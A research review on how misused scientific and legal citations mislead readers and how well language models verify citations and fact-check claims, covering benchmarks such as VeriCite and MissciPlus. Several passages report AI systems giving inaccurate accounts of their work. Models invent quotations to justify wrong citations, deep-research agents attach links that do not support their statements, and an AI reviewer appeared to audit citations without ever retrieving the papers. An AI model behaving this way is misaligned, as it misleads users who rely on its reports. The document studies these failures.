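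Cooper judged the policy on separate evidence and did not treat the bad citations as proof that it was mistaken. In passages quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, he relied on evidence, which the department had not rebutted, that abstinence-only programmes generally fail to delay sex or reduce pregnancies. He therefore needed different documents for his citation verdict and his truth verdict.

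The problem affects more than one government. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had noticed that the report cited nonexistent research. Much like the *Zubulake* filing, the report also attributed an invented quotation to the judge in a real federal court case. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and corrected them. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations stood.

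### Do scientific references make a false claim more convincing?

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the reference numbers in medical articles "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". Experiments suggest that citations do make people more likely to believe a claim, though not everyone and not always by much.

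O'Brien and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with American participants. In the first two, everyone read that a government laboratory had created the "Valza Virus", which is fictional, and that officials had covered it up. One version cited scientists at prominent universities and the studies they had supposedly done, and the other cited activists. The third and fourth experiments used claims from real websites that genetically modified (GM) food causes tumours. Those claims were based on an animal study that the journal had since retracted.

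Participants then rated how credible, plausible and convincing the article was. Across the four experiments, the scientific version raised belief by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, the average rating was 3.79 out of 5 for the version with the scientists and 3.38 for the version with the activists.

The effect depended on what people thought of science. Among those with high trust in it the increase was 0.50 standard deviations, and among those with low trust it was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. O’Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience. Their estimates of average belief, on a scale from 1 to 5, put this in a slightly different light:

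| | High trust, activists cited | High trust, scientists cited | Low trust, activists cited | Low trust, scientists cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (virus) | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.90 | 3.82 |
| Experiment 2 (virus) | 2.83 | 3.48 | 3.32 | 3.55 |
| Experiment 3 (GM food) | 2.98 | 3.59 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

People who trusted science were much more sceptical of the activists' version than people with low trust. Most of this difference disappeared when the article cited scientists, but the high-trust group did not end up believing it more than the low-trust group in any of the three experiments. Sharing followed the same pattern in the first experiment. The estimated share of high-trust participants who voted to send the article to a class rose from 59% to 76% when it cited scientists, while the share of low-trust participants was about 90% for both versions.

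Knowing how research works gave only partial protection. Participants who scored well on a test of scientific method believed the false articles less overall. In the third experiment, however, the scientific version raised their belief more than it did for participants who scored badly. A later analysis traced this to the article that described the retracted study in detail. The researchers had not predicted the result and did not see it in the other experiments, so it may be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that these readers had learned to look for peer-reviewed experiments, and the article did not mention the retraction.

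In the fourth experiment, some participants first listed three occasions when people had needed to think for themselves, while others listed interesting landscapes. Among the 382 who passed an attention check, average belief was lower in the group that wrote about thinking for themselves (3.23) than in the landscape group (3.54). The effect was about the same whether the article cited scientists or activists. Because every article was false, the experiment cannot show whether the exercise made people better judges of evidence or just more suspicious of everything.

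### Smaller effects and null results

A more recent experiment, Kuru and Zhang's *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (2026), found less. It surveyed 900 adults in Singapore in January 2024. Some read false claims about COVID-19 vaccines or GM food in plain language. Others read such claims in a formal tone, with made-up statistics, a table of results and an unjustified conclusion about cause and effect. A control group read about the rules of baseball. Half of the false messages ended with an angry paragraph about censorship.

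Without the censorship paragraph, presenting the false claims in a scientific style raised their credibility by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.38 standard deviations), making them about as credible as the baseball text. The accusation of censorship did not increase credibility, and when it was included, the scientific version's advantage shrank to 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

Higher credibility did not always change what people thought or planned to do. Kuru and Zhang found no significant effect on how risky people thought the vaccines were or whether they planned to get one. For GM food, people who read the scientific version saw more risk than the baseball group. They were also less willing to buy it, but only when the censorship paragraph was left out. One possible explanation is that Singaporeans highly trust their institutions. Many had also presumably made up their minds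 about COVID-19 vaccines by 2024, whereas nobody in the American experiments had heard of the Valza Virus.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a citation. O'Brien and colleagues compared scientists with activists, so part of the difference may come from distrust of activists. Kuru and Zhang changed the tone, numbers and layout together, so they cannot say which mattered. They cite a 2026 study of posts on X by Harrando, Cordova and Edelmann, who found that misinformation spread more widely when it invoked a scientific authority, as in "according to the CDC". Such phrases are closer to how people cite sources in everyday use, but the study measured sharing, not belief.

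Corrections that cite scientific sources can also fail to persuade. In *When scientific sources fail to convince*, Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026) simulated a WhatsApp conversation where someone answered false claims about COVID-19 vaccines with scientific evidence. The correction backfired when they set the conversation in early 2021, a time of great uncertainty, and had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024. The second result fits the American finding that references to scientists did not sway people with little trust in science. If this pattern holds, a fact-checker who answers a misused study with a link to a better one will have the most difficulty persuading the readers who most need the correction. Lande-Brenner and colleagues found that such corrections worked better when people were encouraged to think about evidence.

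### Do readers open the source?

Anyone who misrepresents a source risks being caught if readers look it up. The experiments above show how a scientific reference affects belief when nobody checks it. They provide little evidence about what happens when readers do check, because they measured belief right after people read the message, and much of the cited research was invented.

There are signs that this is normal. In March, HealthDay (2026) reported on a Harris Poll which found that many Americans share articles about science and medicine after reading only the headline. People who don't open an article before sharing it are unlikely to open the study it cites. The poll probably understates the problem, since even someone who reads the whole article may never click on its sources.

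## Can a machine tell whether the cited document supports the claim?

Software could check the sources that readers don't open. It would have to work out which statement a citation covers, obtain the document, find the relevant part and judge whether it supports the statement. Most experiments test only that final judgement and give the model the correct results of the earlier steps. In practice, a mistake in any of those steps can make the final judgement wrong.

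### Which statement does the citation cover?

A citation marker shows where a source is cited but not how much of the text the source is meant to support. Liu and colleagues reproduce a sentence from a published paper that links high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but the cited study does not examine cancer. A checker will flag the citation if it tests the whole sentence against the study, but not if it tests only the part about heart disease and stroke.

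Some programs use a fixed rule to decide which sentences a citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This matches how language models often cite, but it also treats the writer's own comments as claims the source should support.

Some citations aren't meant to support the sentence they're attached to. In the court opinions and legal briefs that Verma studied, about 30% of citations record the history of a case, give background or point to a contrary authority. A program that checked all of these for support would raise many false alarms. Verma also asked a language model to alter only the statement that belonged to a particular citation, and it often changed other parts of the passage too. A model with this problem may also have trouble isolating the claim it is supposed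 to check.

### Getting the right document

Programs are good at checking whether a reference is genuine, but obtaining the cited document's text is harder. The system in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) sorted 2,450 test references by whether their details matched a real publication, with about 97% accuracy.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten AI systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, gave in their answers. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. The team looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy to show that the page had once existed. These invented links made up 3% to 13% of all links, though the archive is incomplete, so a few of the pages may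 have been real. An archived copy can also help in judging whether a page supports a claim, because the page may have changed since someone cited it.

Many publishers block automated visitors. In a larger test by Rao and colleagues, 7% to 17% of links led to a refusal, mostly from academic publishers, but an audit with a full web browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live. A program that treats blocked pages as nonexistent will therefore flag real citations as fabricated. If it uses the free abstract instead, it may miss the details of method that show a source was misrepresented.

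A working link can lead to the wrong paper. Liu and colleagues describe a study of moth mating that thousands of unrelated papers cite because of an error in the system that turns permanent document identifiers into links. One of those papers cites it for the use of organic materials in electronics. A checker would correctly report that the moth study doesn't support the statement, but the writers may well have meant to cite a different paper that does.

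The checker also has to check whether a journal has retracted the paper, and it can't rely on a model's memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. Looking up the paper's status works much better. The research catalogue OpenAlex flags 392 of 397 retracted papers from a random sample, according to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026).

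Many authors apparently don't check whether the papers they cite have been retracted. Of those 397 papers, 53% were cited at least once by a work that appeared a year or more after the retraction. The researchers tried to find out how these later works use the retracted papers, but publishers' websites blocked their automated reader. In the 24 citations they could confirm, no author mentions the retraction, and 15 of the citations rely on the retracted paper's results. A retraction matters more for judging whether a claim is true than for judging whether the cited paper supports it.

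### Finding the relevant passage

Many test collections for scientific claims use only abstracts as evidence. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, object that an abstract can omit important details or be overstated itself. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers and had eight language models look for support in the rest of each paper, including its tables and figures. The models read short extracts because they tend to miss things in long texts. In a manual check of 100 of the resulting claim-evidence pairs, over 91% were correct. When the models disagreed, they had usually found the same core passage but included different amounts of surrounding text.

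That is encouraging for ordinary claims, but searching for support is the wrong approach when a claim misrepresents its source. In the 2005 chloroquine study, it will quickly turn up the true finding behind the claim, which appears to confirm it. The sentences about primate cells and the older virus matter more, but a search based on the claim's wording may rank them much lower. Other studies, such as the one with no unmasked comparison group, contain no sentence that reveals the problem.

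### VeriCite: judging a passage that someone else has found

VeriCite, the collection Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves out these difficulties and tests only the judgement of whether a passage supports a claim. It contains 1,453 citing sentences, each with a passage from the cited paper. About a third of the sentences report the passage correctly. Each of the rest contains one of nine kinds of error.

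The material comes from two older collections. One, SciCiteVal, already contained distorted citations, which two researchers sorted by type. The other consists of questions and answers about papers on language technology. Annotators turned each answer into a correct citing sentence, then introduced an error, for example by changing a number or broadening the claim, and recorded what was wrong.

The examples in the table are invented, and all cite the passage "In 400 adults, the medicine shortened colds by one day". The last column gives the range of F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for eight language models with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

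| Type | Example of a citing sentence | Number in VeriCite | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The medicine shortened adults' colds by a day." | 504 | 78–86 |
| No evidence | "The medicine is cheap to produce." | 431 | 92–99 |
| Numeric error | "The medicine shortened colds by three days." | 85 | 73–87 |
| Opposite | "The medicine did not shorten colds." | 92 | 62–75 |
| Entity error | "The medicine shortened flu by one day." | 116 | 39–55 |
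| Tortured phrase (an odd substitute for a standard term) | "The medicine shortened the ordinary chill by one day." | 47 | 26–82 |
| Over-generalisation | "The medicine shortens respiratory infections." | 74 | 28–53 |
| Over-specific | "The medicine shortens colds in women over 60." | 61 | 17–52 |
| Partial evidence | "The medicine shortened colds and had no side effects." | 25 | 19–43 |
| Other | (Errors that fit no other type) | 18 | 0–6 |

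The models, which include OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to choose one of the ten labels. Their macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, was between 47 and 60. Liu and colleagues then merged the nine error types and scored the models only on whether they had distinguished correct citations from incorrect ones. They report scores of 92 to 97.

Those higher scores are inconsistent with the others. Merging the error types can't change how well a model recognises correct citations, and no model scored above 86 for that label. Even a perfect 100 for incorrect citations would bring the average to only 93. Working back from the scores for the "correct" label gives overall results of roughly 80 to 90. In both sets of figures, the models are much better at detecting that a citation is wrong than at identifying the type of error.

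### Which errors stay hard?

"No evidence" is the easiest label and accounts for nearly half of the incorrect citations. Many of the "no evidence" cases probably involve passages unrelated to the sentence, which a model can recognise by topic alone. SciCiteVal has a separate class for such passages.

Over-generalisation and partial evidence are harder to detect because most of the sentence matches the passage. The model has to detect that "respiratory infections" covers more than colds, or that nothing in the passage concerns side effects. Reasoning helps with this kind of comparison, and it raised the ten-label score by an average of 13 points across the seven models that can run with or without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rose from 3 to 39 on over-generalisation and from 3 to 40 on over-specific citations. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse with reasoning on.

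In one published paper, researchers wrote that they had held three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of the studies they cited had only counted how many groups other researchers used, which ranged from 1 to 96. The team behind that study later looked at 205 articles that referred to it and found that about half had presented this description as a recommendation. A program that checked only the topic and the numbers could easily miss the difference.

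The low scores for entity errors and tortured phrases are more surprising, since the mistake is often a single word. According to Liu and colleagues, the models' written reasoning shows that they tend to correct the word silently and then judge the corrected sentence. Guessing what a writer meant is usually helpful, but a citation checker has to judge the sentence as written. In one case, a citing sentence had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus detected the difference, labeled it "a minor typo" and marked the citation correct.

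Some of these "mistakes" are debatable. According to one sentence, a new dataset had 300 more annotations than an older one, but the real difference was 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference and accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Many readers would agree. In another case, GPT-6.1-sol rejected a detail that the annotators thought the passage implied. The eight models split three to five on that citation.

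One way to handle such cases is to score how much each claim exaggerates, as James and colleagues do on a scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Two human raters who judged a small sample agreed fairly well with the automated scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62). Such a score would put the 278 annotations near one end of the scale and a claim of a cure based on cell cultures near the other.

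VeriCite probably makes the task look easier than it is. The model never has to search the paper, and most of the incorrect citations were made by deliberately changing a sentence that matched the passage. Someone who stretches a study to sell a cure starts from the conclusion, so their claim may not be a slightly altered version of an accurate sentence. The papers also come mainly from machine learning, a field the models handle well. Tests that give a model real health misinformation and the full study are closer to the actual problem, and the next section covers them.

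### The right document, but the wrong page

Even when given the cited passage, a model can wrongly treat it as support for a claim because the two share a topic. Verma tested this with legal citations, which often name an exact page. Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some citations and changed only the page in others. Each model received the legal paragraph and the text at the cited location, and had to classify the citation as sound or unsound.

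The 14 model configurations, with models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may support the statement, but not enough to explain the gap.

The models' explanations are more worrying than the misses, because a lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. One brief quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the citation to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" a sentence that isn't there. The models invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the missed errors that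 Verma examined.

A stricter prompt told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. They caught more wrong pages but also rejected more sound citations. With GPT-5 on court opinions, detection rose from 56% to 69% and false alarms from 12% to 17%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms tripled to 36%. The extra false alarms matter when a system checks thousands of claims, most of them honest, as a later section explains.

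Ordinary software could help check quotations. Of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted and that included a quotation, 92% quoted words that were not on the cited page. A simple text search would catch most of these errors, although it would have to allow for small changes in wording and punctuation.

### Wrong citations in AI-written reports

AI systems also misrepresent sources. "Deep research" agents search the web, read many pages and write a long report with links. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write such reports to answer research questions. Their program extracted each cited statement, opened the link and asked a language model to judge the statement against the linked page.

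For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. The third measure, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would be reassured, even though the pages did not support many of the statements.

This "factual accuracy" measures whether statements match their cited pages. A statement scores 1 if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. A true statement with the wrong link scores 0, so GPT-5 Mini's 39% doesn't mean that 61% of what it wrote was false. The rule that extends a citation back over uncited sentences probably lowers the scores too. Another language model judged the statements, and the team had calibrated it by reviewing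 50 to 100 of its decisions.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make per report. The table gives the share of cited statements that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as the material grows. That is plausible, but longer reports may also contain longer stretches of text with a single link at the end, which would lower their scores on this measure. The figures have no margins of error, and a report based on two searches can't contain many citations. The fall is much clearer for GPT-5.4 than for Claude.

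VeriCite and the audit measure different abilities, which is why models recognise wrong citations well in VeriCite but produce many in their own reports. In VeriCite, a model compares one sentence with one short passage. To write a report, it has to take facts from many pages, combine them and remember where each came from. The audit itself depends on the ability that VeriCite tests, because a model judged the citations.

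In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three openly available research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to each other. To find where mistakes arose, they compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

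Hirsch and colleagues also distinguish invented statements, which nothing in an agent's material supports, from lost citations. In the second case, the agent reports its material faithfully but drops the link, keeps only some of the links it needs, or relies on a note that never had one. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports arose with the agent that assembles the text. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were statements that matched its notes but had missing or inadequate citations. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

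When Hirsch and colleagues told the final agent to avoid uncited information and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes, the share of statements with adequate citations rose by about five percentage points. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes related research which found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. If so, a link after a sentence is weak evidence that the model took the sentence from that page.

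### Does the checker actually open the source?

An automated auditor can appear to check citations without reading the cited documents. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 45 citation errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and another 45 in 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from a slightly altered value to a reversed conclusion. They asked AI reviewers to find what was wrong with each paper.

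In astrophysics, the team's own system, Skepthical, caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical has to fetch each cited paper before it judges the statement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had detailed instructions and access to the same archive of papers, but the records of its work show that it never retrieved a paper.

In machine learning the advantage disappeared. Skepthical caught 53% of the errors and the best systems that didn't have to fetch the papers caught 58% to 60%, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned this literature. A reviewer with general knowledge of the field could spot 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Memory is little help with a new preprint or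 an obscure report, and a writer who wants to mislead can choose a source that few people know. Even with access to the cited papers, Skepthical missed about half of the errors.

In a smaller test, reported in *SCIENTIST CREW*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) redirected five citations in a finished paper to papers that didn't support the claims. Their auditor found all five in each of three runs and raised no false alarm on six untouched citations. It read only abstracts, and the planted errors were much like the unrelated cases that Verma's models caught almost every time. The test gives little evidence of whether the auditor would catch a claim that cites the right paper but overstates its finding.

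People who read two papers written by the system found overstated findings that its checks had missed. One sentence referred to "linear classifiers" in general, although the study had tested only one kind. A separate claim auditor had passed that sentence because the underlying result was real. Nguyen and Bagci then made the auditor list what a study had *not* tested before judging its sentences. Across five papers, it caught four of the five overstated sentences that people had found, up from three. The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing those sentences, so the improvement still needs to be tested on new papers.

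## What happens when a fact-checking model is shown the misused source?

In VeriCite, the model always receives a passage that settles the question. Real misinformation is harder to check because there may be no document that contradicts it. Most automated systems refute a claim by finding counter-evidence. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue that this method cannot work for most false claims, and that professional fact-checkers usually use a different one.

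FEVER, a well-known collection of test claims, includes the false statement "Telemundo is an English-language television network". Any description of the broadcaster as Spanish-language contradicts it. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, checked a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Reliable outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had any reason to write that vaccine makers would not be killing sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it relied on a false assumption, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

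Glockner and colleagues call a document *global counter-evidence* if it rules out a claim regardless of why anyone made it. *Local counter-evidence* shows only that the claimant's reasons fail. For example, a false claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 was based on tax legislation. The legislation doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't specifically contradict it either, so it counts against the claim only if the checker knows that the claimant relied on it.

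To see which kind of counter-evidence fact-checkers use, the researchers read 100 articles about false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or impostor messages. In 35 of the other 75, the fact-checkers used local counter-evidence, and in 14 they showed that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article. These 49 refutations (65%) depended on knowing the claimant's source. Only 20 relied on global counter-evidence. The categories can overlap, so the exact split is debatable, but two of the researchers agreed on nine of ten claims in a pilot.

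A program that has only the text of a claim can't easily identify its source, because a distorted claim may be quite different from the document behind it. A link from the claimant removes most of this difficulty. Claims that cite a real source should therefore be among the easier ones to refute, if the program reads the source and detects the distortion.

### Evidence that gives away the answer

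Glockner and colleagues require the evidence in a realistic test to be *sufficient*, meaning a person could justify the verdict from it, and *unleaked*, meaning it contains no information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. They surveyed 16 collections of claims. In six, the only false claims were artificial, such as altered versions of true ones, so counter-evidence was certain to exist. None of the other ten, which contained real misinformation, met both requirements.

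They then measured the leaks in MultiFC, a large collection that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from Google searches. An automatic search for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. The researchers also read samples by hand and found leaks for 97 of 100 claims that the search had flagged and 32 of 100 that it had not, which suggests that the true share is about 77%. Excluding fact-checking sites would not remove every leak, because other sites repeat their verdicts. One leaked snippet came from a Pinterest page that described a story about a country singer's will as fake news.

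Leaks make a model look much better than it is. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's verdicts. It got 59% right where the evidence contained a leak and 26% where it did not. Overall, it got 52% right when it saw both the claim and the snippets and 51% when it saw only the snippets, so it could score almost as well without checking the claim.

Removing the leaks can leave a model with worse evidence. Of the 100 claims that the automatic search had not flagged, 40 had supporting evidence, and for 35 of those the evidence was itself misinformation.

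The problem persists with chatbots that search the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Without search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of about 10 to 30. GPT-4o scored 50 points higher with web search than without it, but 46% of its answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

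When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233% on average and GPT-4o reached 90. They conclude that the models lack the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. Their experiment can't really show this, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and a model could score well by copying it.

In practice, using an old fact-check is sensible. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that misleading claims often repeat, so earlier fact-checks are very effective for debunking them, although researchers regard using them as cheating. A high score with leaked evidence shows that a system can recognise a familiar claim, but it is a poor guide to how the system would handle a new one.

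Some newer test material has fewer leaks. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that, after fact-checking sites are filtered out, only 4.1% of the evidence in a collection called QuanTemp++ is more recent than the claim. The figure is approximate because many of the dates come from web addresses and search snippets.

### Three tasks with the original study

MissciPlus, the extension of Missci, avoids leaked documents by giving a model only passages from the study that the claim misuses. It reserves 84 of its 114 arguments for testing. Two biology students made 2,257 judgements to link the arguments to passages. The misused chloroquine study has 29 passages, and one contains the kernel and everything needed to expose all three false premises.

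Glockner and colleagues divide the work into three tasks and, for each one, give the model the correct results of the earlier tasks. In the task of finding the passage behind a claim, GPT-4 ranked a correct passage first for 74% of claims, choosing from the handful of passages per study that the annotators had examined. A random order put a correct passage first for 36% of claims. Ranking the passages in the order they appear in the study did so for 48%, so many claims seem to rest on the opening parts of a study.

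To find the passages that undermine the claim, a model has to work out how someone got from the study to the claim, then consider whether each passage breaks that reasoning. An ordinary search for evidence looks for text that agrees or disagrees with the claim. The statement that researchers used cell cultures does neither, and it matters only because the claim applies a result from those cultures to patients. The task also differs from checking a multi-hop claim, where the model joins facts from several documents to reach a verdict.

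Programs that only compared texts were best at finding passages that undermine a claim. INSTRUCTOR, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning, ranked such a passage first for 65% of claims when it searched the whole study. A word-matching program did so for 62%, and for models trained for fact-checking the figure was 33% to 46%.

The higher figures probably overstate the programs' ability. Each program received the claim and a passage containing its kernel of truth, and that passage often also contains details that undermine the claim. A program that looks for similar text can therefore succeed by returning the passage it already has. Glockner and colleagues found that INSTRUCTOR's lead seemed to come from such passages and narrowed when they removed those passages. They conclude that INSTRUCTOR doesn't really capture what makes a passage undermine the claim.

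In the remaining task, the model receives the relevant passages and has to state the false premises and name their fallacy classes. With up to five answers per claim, GPT-4 Turbo recovered 21% to 25% of the annotated gaps, depending on the prompt, compared with 30% to 33% from the short summaries in Missci. It found at least one gap for 44% to 50% of the claims and gave none of the expected reasons for rejecting the others. These scores may be too low. An automatic judge with an accuracy of about 80% assigned them, and it could not credit valid gaps that the annotators had missed.

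### The study made false claims more believable

A system could still reject a false claim without explaining the error. To test this, Glockner and colleagues trained versions of DeBERTaV3, a small language model from the early 2020s, on three collections of scientific claims. These models gave the right verdict for 82% to 91% of the test claims in those collections. On the 84 false claims in MissciPlus, they labelled 37% to 56% as supported and only 5% to 20% as refuted. They labelled the rest as mixed or "not enough information".

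The models' verdicts on single passages suggest why. When a passage contained the kernel of truth, they usually chose "supported", and it made little difference whether the passage also revealed a gap. Given the chloroquine study, such a model would base its verdict on the finding that the drug reduced infection and give little weight to the words "Vero E6 cells" beside it.

Glockner and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, with and without the relevant passages. For comparison, they used 100 true health claims from two of the other collections. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

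| Information and task | False claims called true | False claims called false | True claims called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only: write a fact-check | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Claim only: judge whether it is true | 4% | 68% | 50% |
| Claim and passages: judge whether it is true | 27% | 34% | 55% |

The passages made GPT-4 much more likely to accept a false claim without clearly helping it to recognise true ones. The other three models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, also accepted more false claims with the passages (24% to 44%) than without them (0% to 8%).

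The good results without the study are weak evidence of reasoning. Fact-checkers publish their work widely, so a model may have absorbed their verdicts in training, which is another form of leaked evidence. A model that tends to answer "false" will also score well when every claim is false. When asked directly, Llama 2 called all the false claims false, but it also called 69% of the true claims false.

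GPT-4 also did somewhat better than the 34% in the last row suggests. It answered "not enough information" for another 39% of the false claims. That is often the right verdict on a citation, since a study of cells neither proves nor disproves that a drug works in patients. GPT-4 clearly failed on the remaining 27%, which it called true.

### The same claims with newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In August 2026, Ghafoor and colleagues published a test of newer models on the same 84 false claims. They used a short prompt adapted from the MissciPlus experiments and a detailed one of their own. In the detailed prompt, they asked the model for a citation verdict, meaning whether the claim faithfully represents the study, and told it to look for findings that the claim distorts or exaggerates.

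In each cell, the first figure is the share of false claims the model called correct, and the second is the share it called incorrect. The model labeled most of the rest "not enough information".

| Evidence and prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 8% / 85% | 13% / 77% | 9% / 79% | 5% / 82% |
| Passages, short prompt | 19% / 42% | 49% / 35% | not tested | 28% / 32% |
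| Passages, detailed prompt | 19% / 69% | 27% / 48% | 18% / 67% | 20% / 77% |
| Full study, short prompt | 21% / 33% | 32% / 20% | not tested | 31% / 40% |
| Full study, detailed prompt | 16% / 75% | 39% / 45% | 15% / 76% | 24% / 73% |

The main finding from the older models still holds. Every model accepted more false claims, and rejected fewer, when shown the study than when working from memory. Under the short prompt, GPT-5 accepted 19% of the claims after reading the passages, a modest improvement on GPT-4's 27%, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 49%. The prompts are not identical, and with only 84 claims, differences of a few points mean little.

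Asking for a citation verdict mainly led GPT-5 to reject claims that it had previously labelled "not enough information". With the full study, the detailed prompt raised the share of claims that GPT-5 called incorrect from 33% to 75%, but the share that it wrongly accepted fell only from 21% to 16%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of wrongly accepted claims rose.

Ghafoor and colleagues tested no true claims, so part of the improvement may be that the models answered "incorrect" more readily. The researchers acknowledge this and that the models may have seen the fact-checks in training. As a partial check, they tested ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. Three of the models called 70% to 80% of them incorrect, which suggests that memory doesn't fully explain the results, but ten claims are too few to be sure.

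The DeBERTaV3 results are probably dated, since newer systems mostly use much larger models. Searching for passages may also matter less now that a model can read a whole paper at once. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5 rejected more claims when it had the full study (75%) than only the selected passages (69%), but the short prompt produced the opposite result.

Models have probably also become better at explaining what is wrong with a claim. Ghafoor and colleagues accepted 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's lines of reasoning and, as mentioned earlier, 82% of GPT-5's. But these percentages are not comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 21% to 25%, because they cover only claims that the model had already rejected, and the researchers did not limit valid answers to the annotated gaps. Claude's main weakness was its verdicts, since it accepted many false claims but usually had a good reason when it rejected one.

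### Finding fallacies in sound claims

Glockner and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking three of the older models, but not GPT-4, to look for fallacies, then rejecting any claim that had one. Their prompt allowed the answer "no fallacy".

| Model | Found a fallacy in false claims | Found a fallacy in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88% | 78% |
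| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 92% |

Such a detector is almost useless for deciding whether a claim is false. If half of all claims were false, a claim flagged by Llama 3 would have a 53% chance of being false, and one flagged by GPT-3.5 would have a 48% chance.

Training a model to name fallacies does not solve this. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) used a language model to write additional fallacious arguments based on the misused studies, then trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on them. Its F1 score for naming the fallacies in Missci rose by more than 35 points. However, every training example had a fallacy label, so the model never saw a sound argument and had no chance to learn when not to flag a fallacy.

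*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) offers an explanation for these false alarms. A fallacy often has the same form as a legitimate argument. Citing a climatologist on climate change is reasonable, while citing a talk-show host in the same way is an improper appeal to authority. A model can learn to recognise the form without learning to check whether the person is an expert. Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because their sound examples rarely resemble a fallacy. Annotators found only three that did in a sample of 183.

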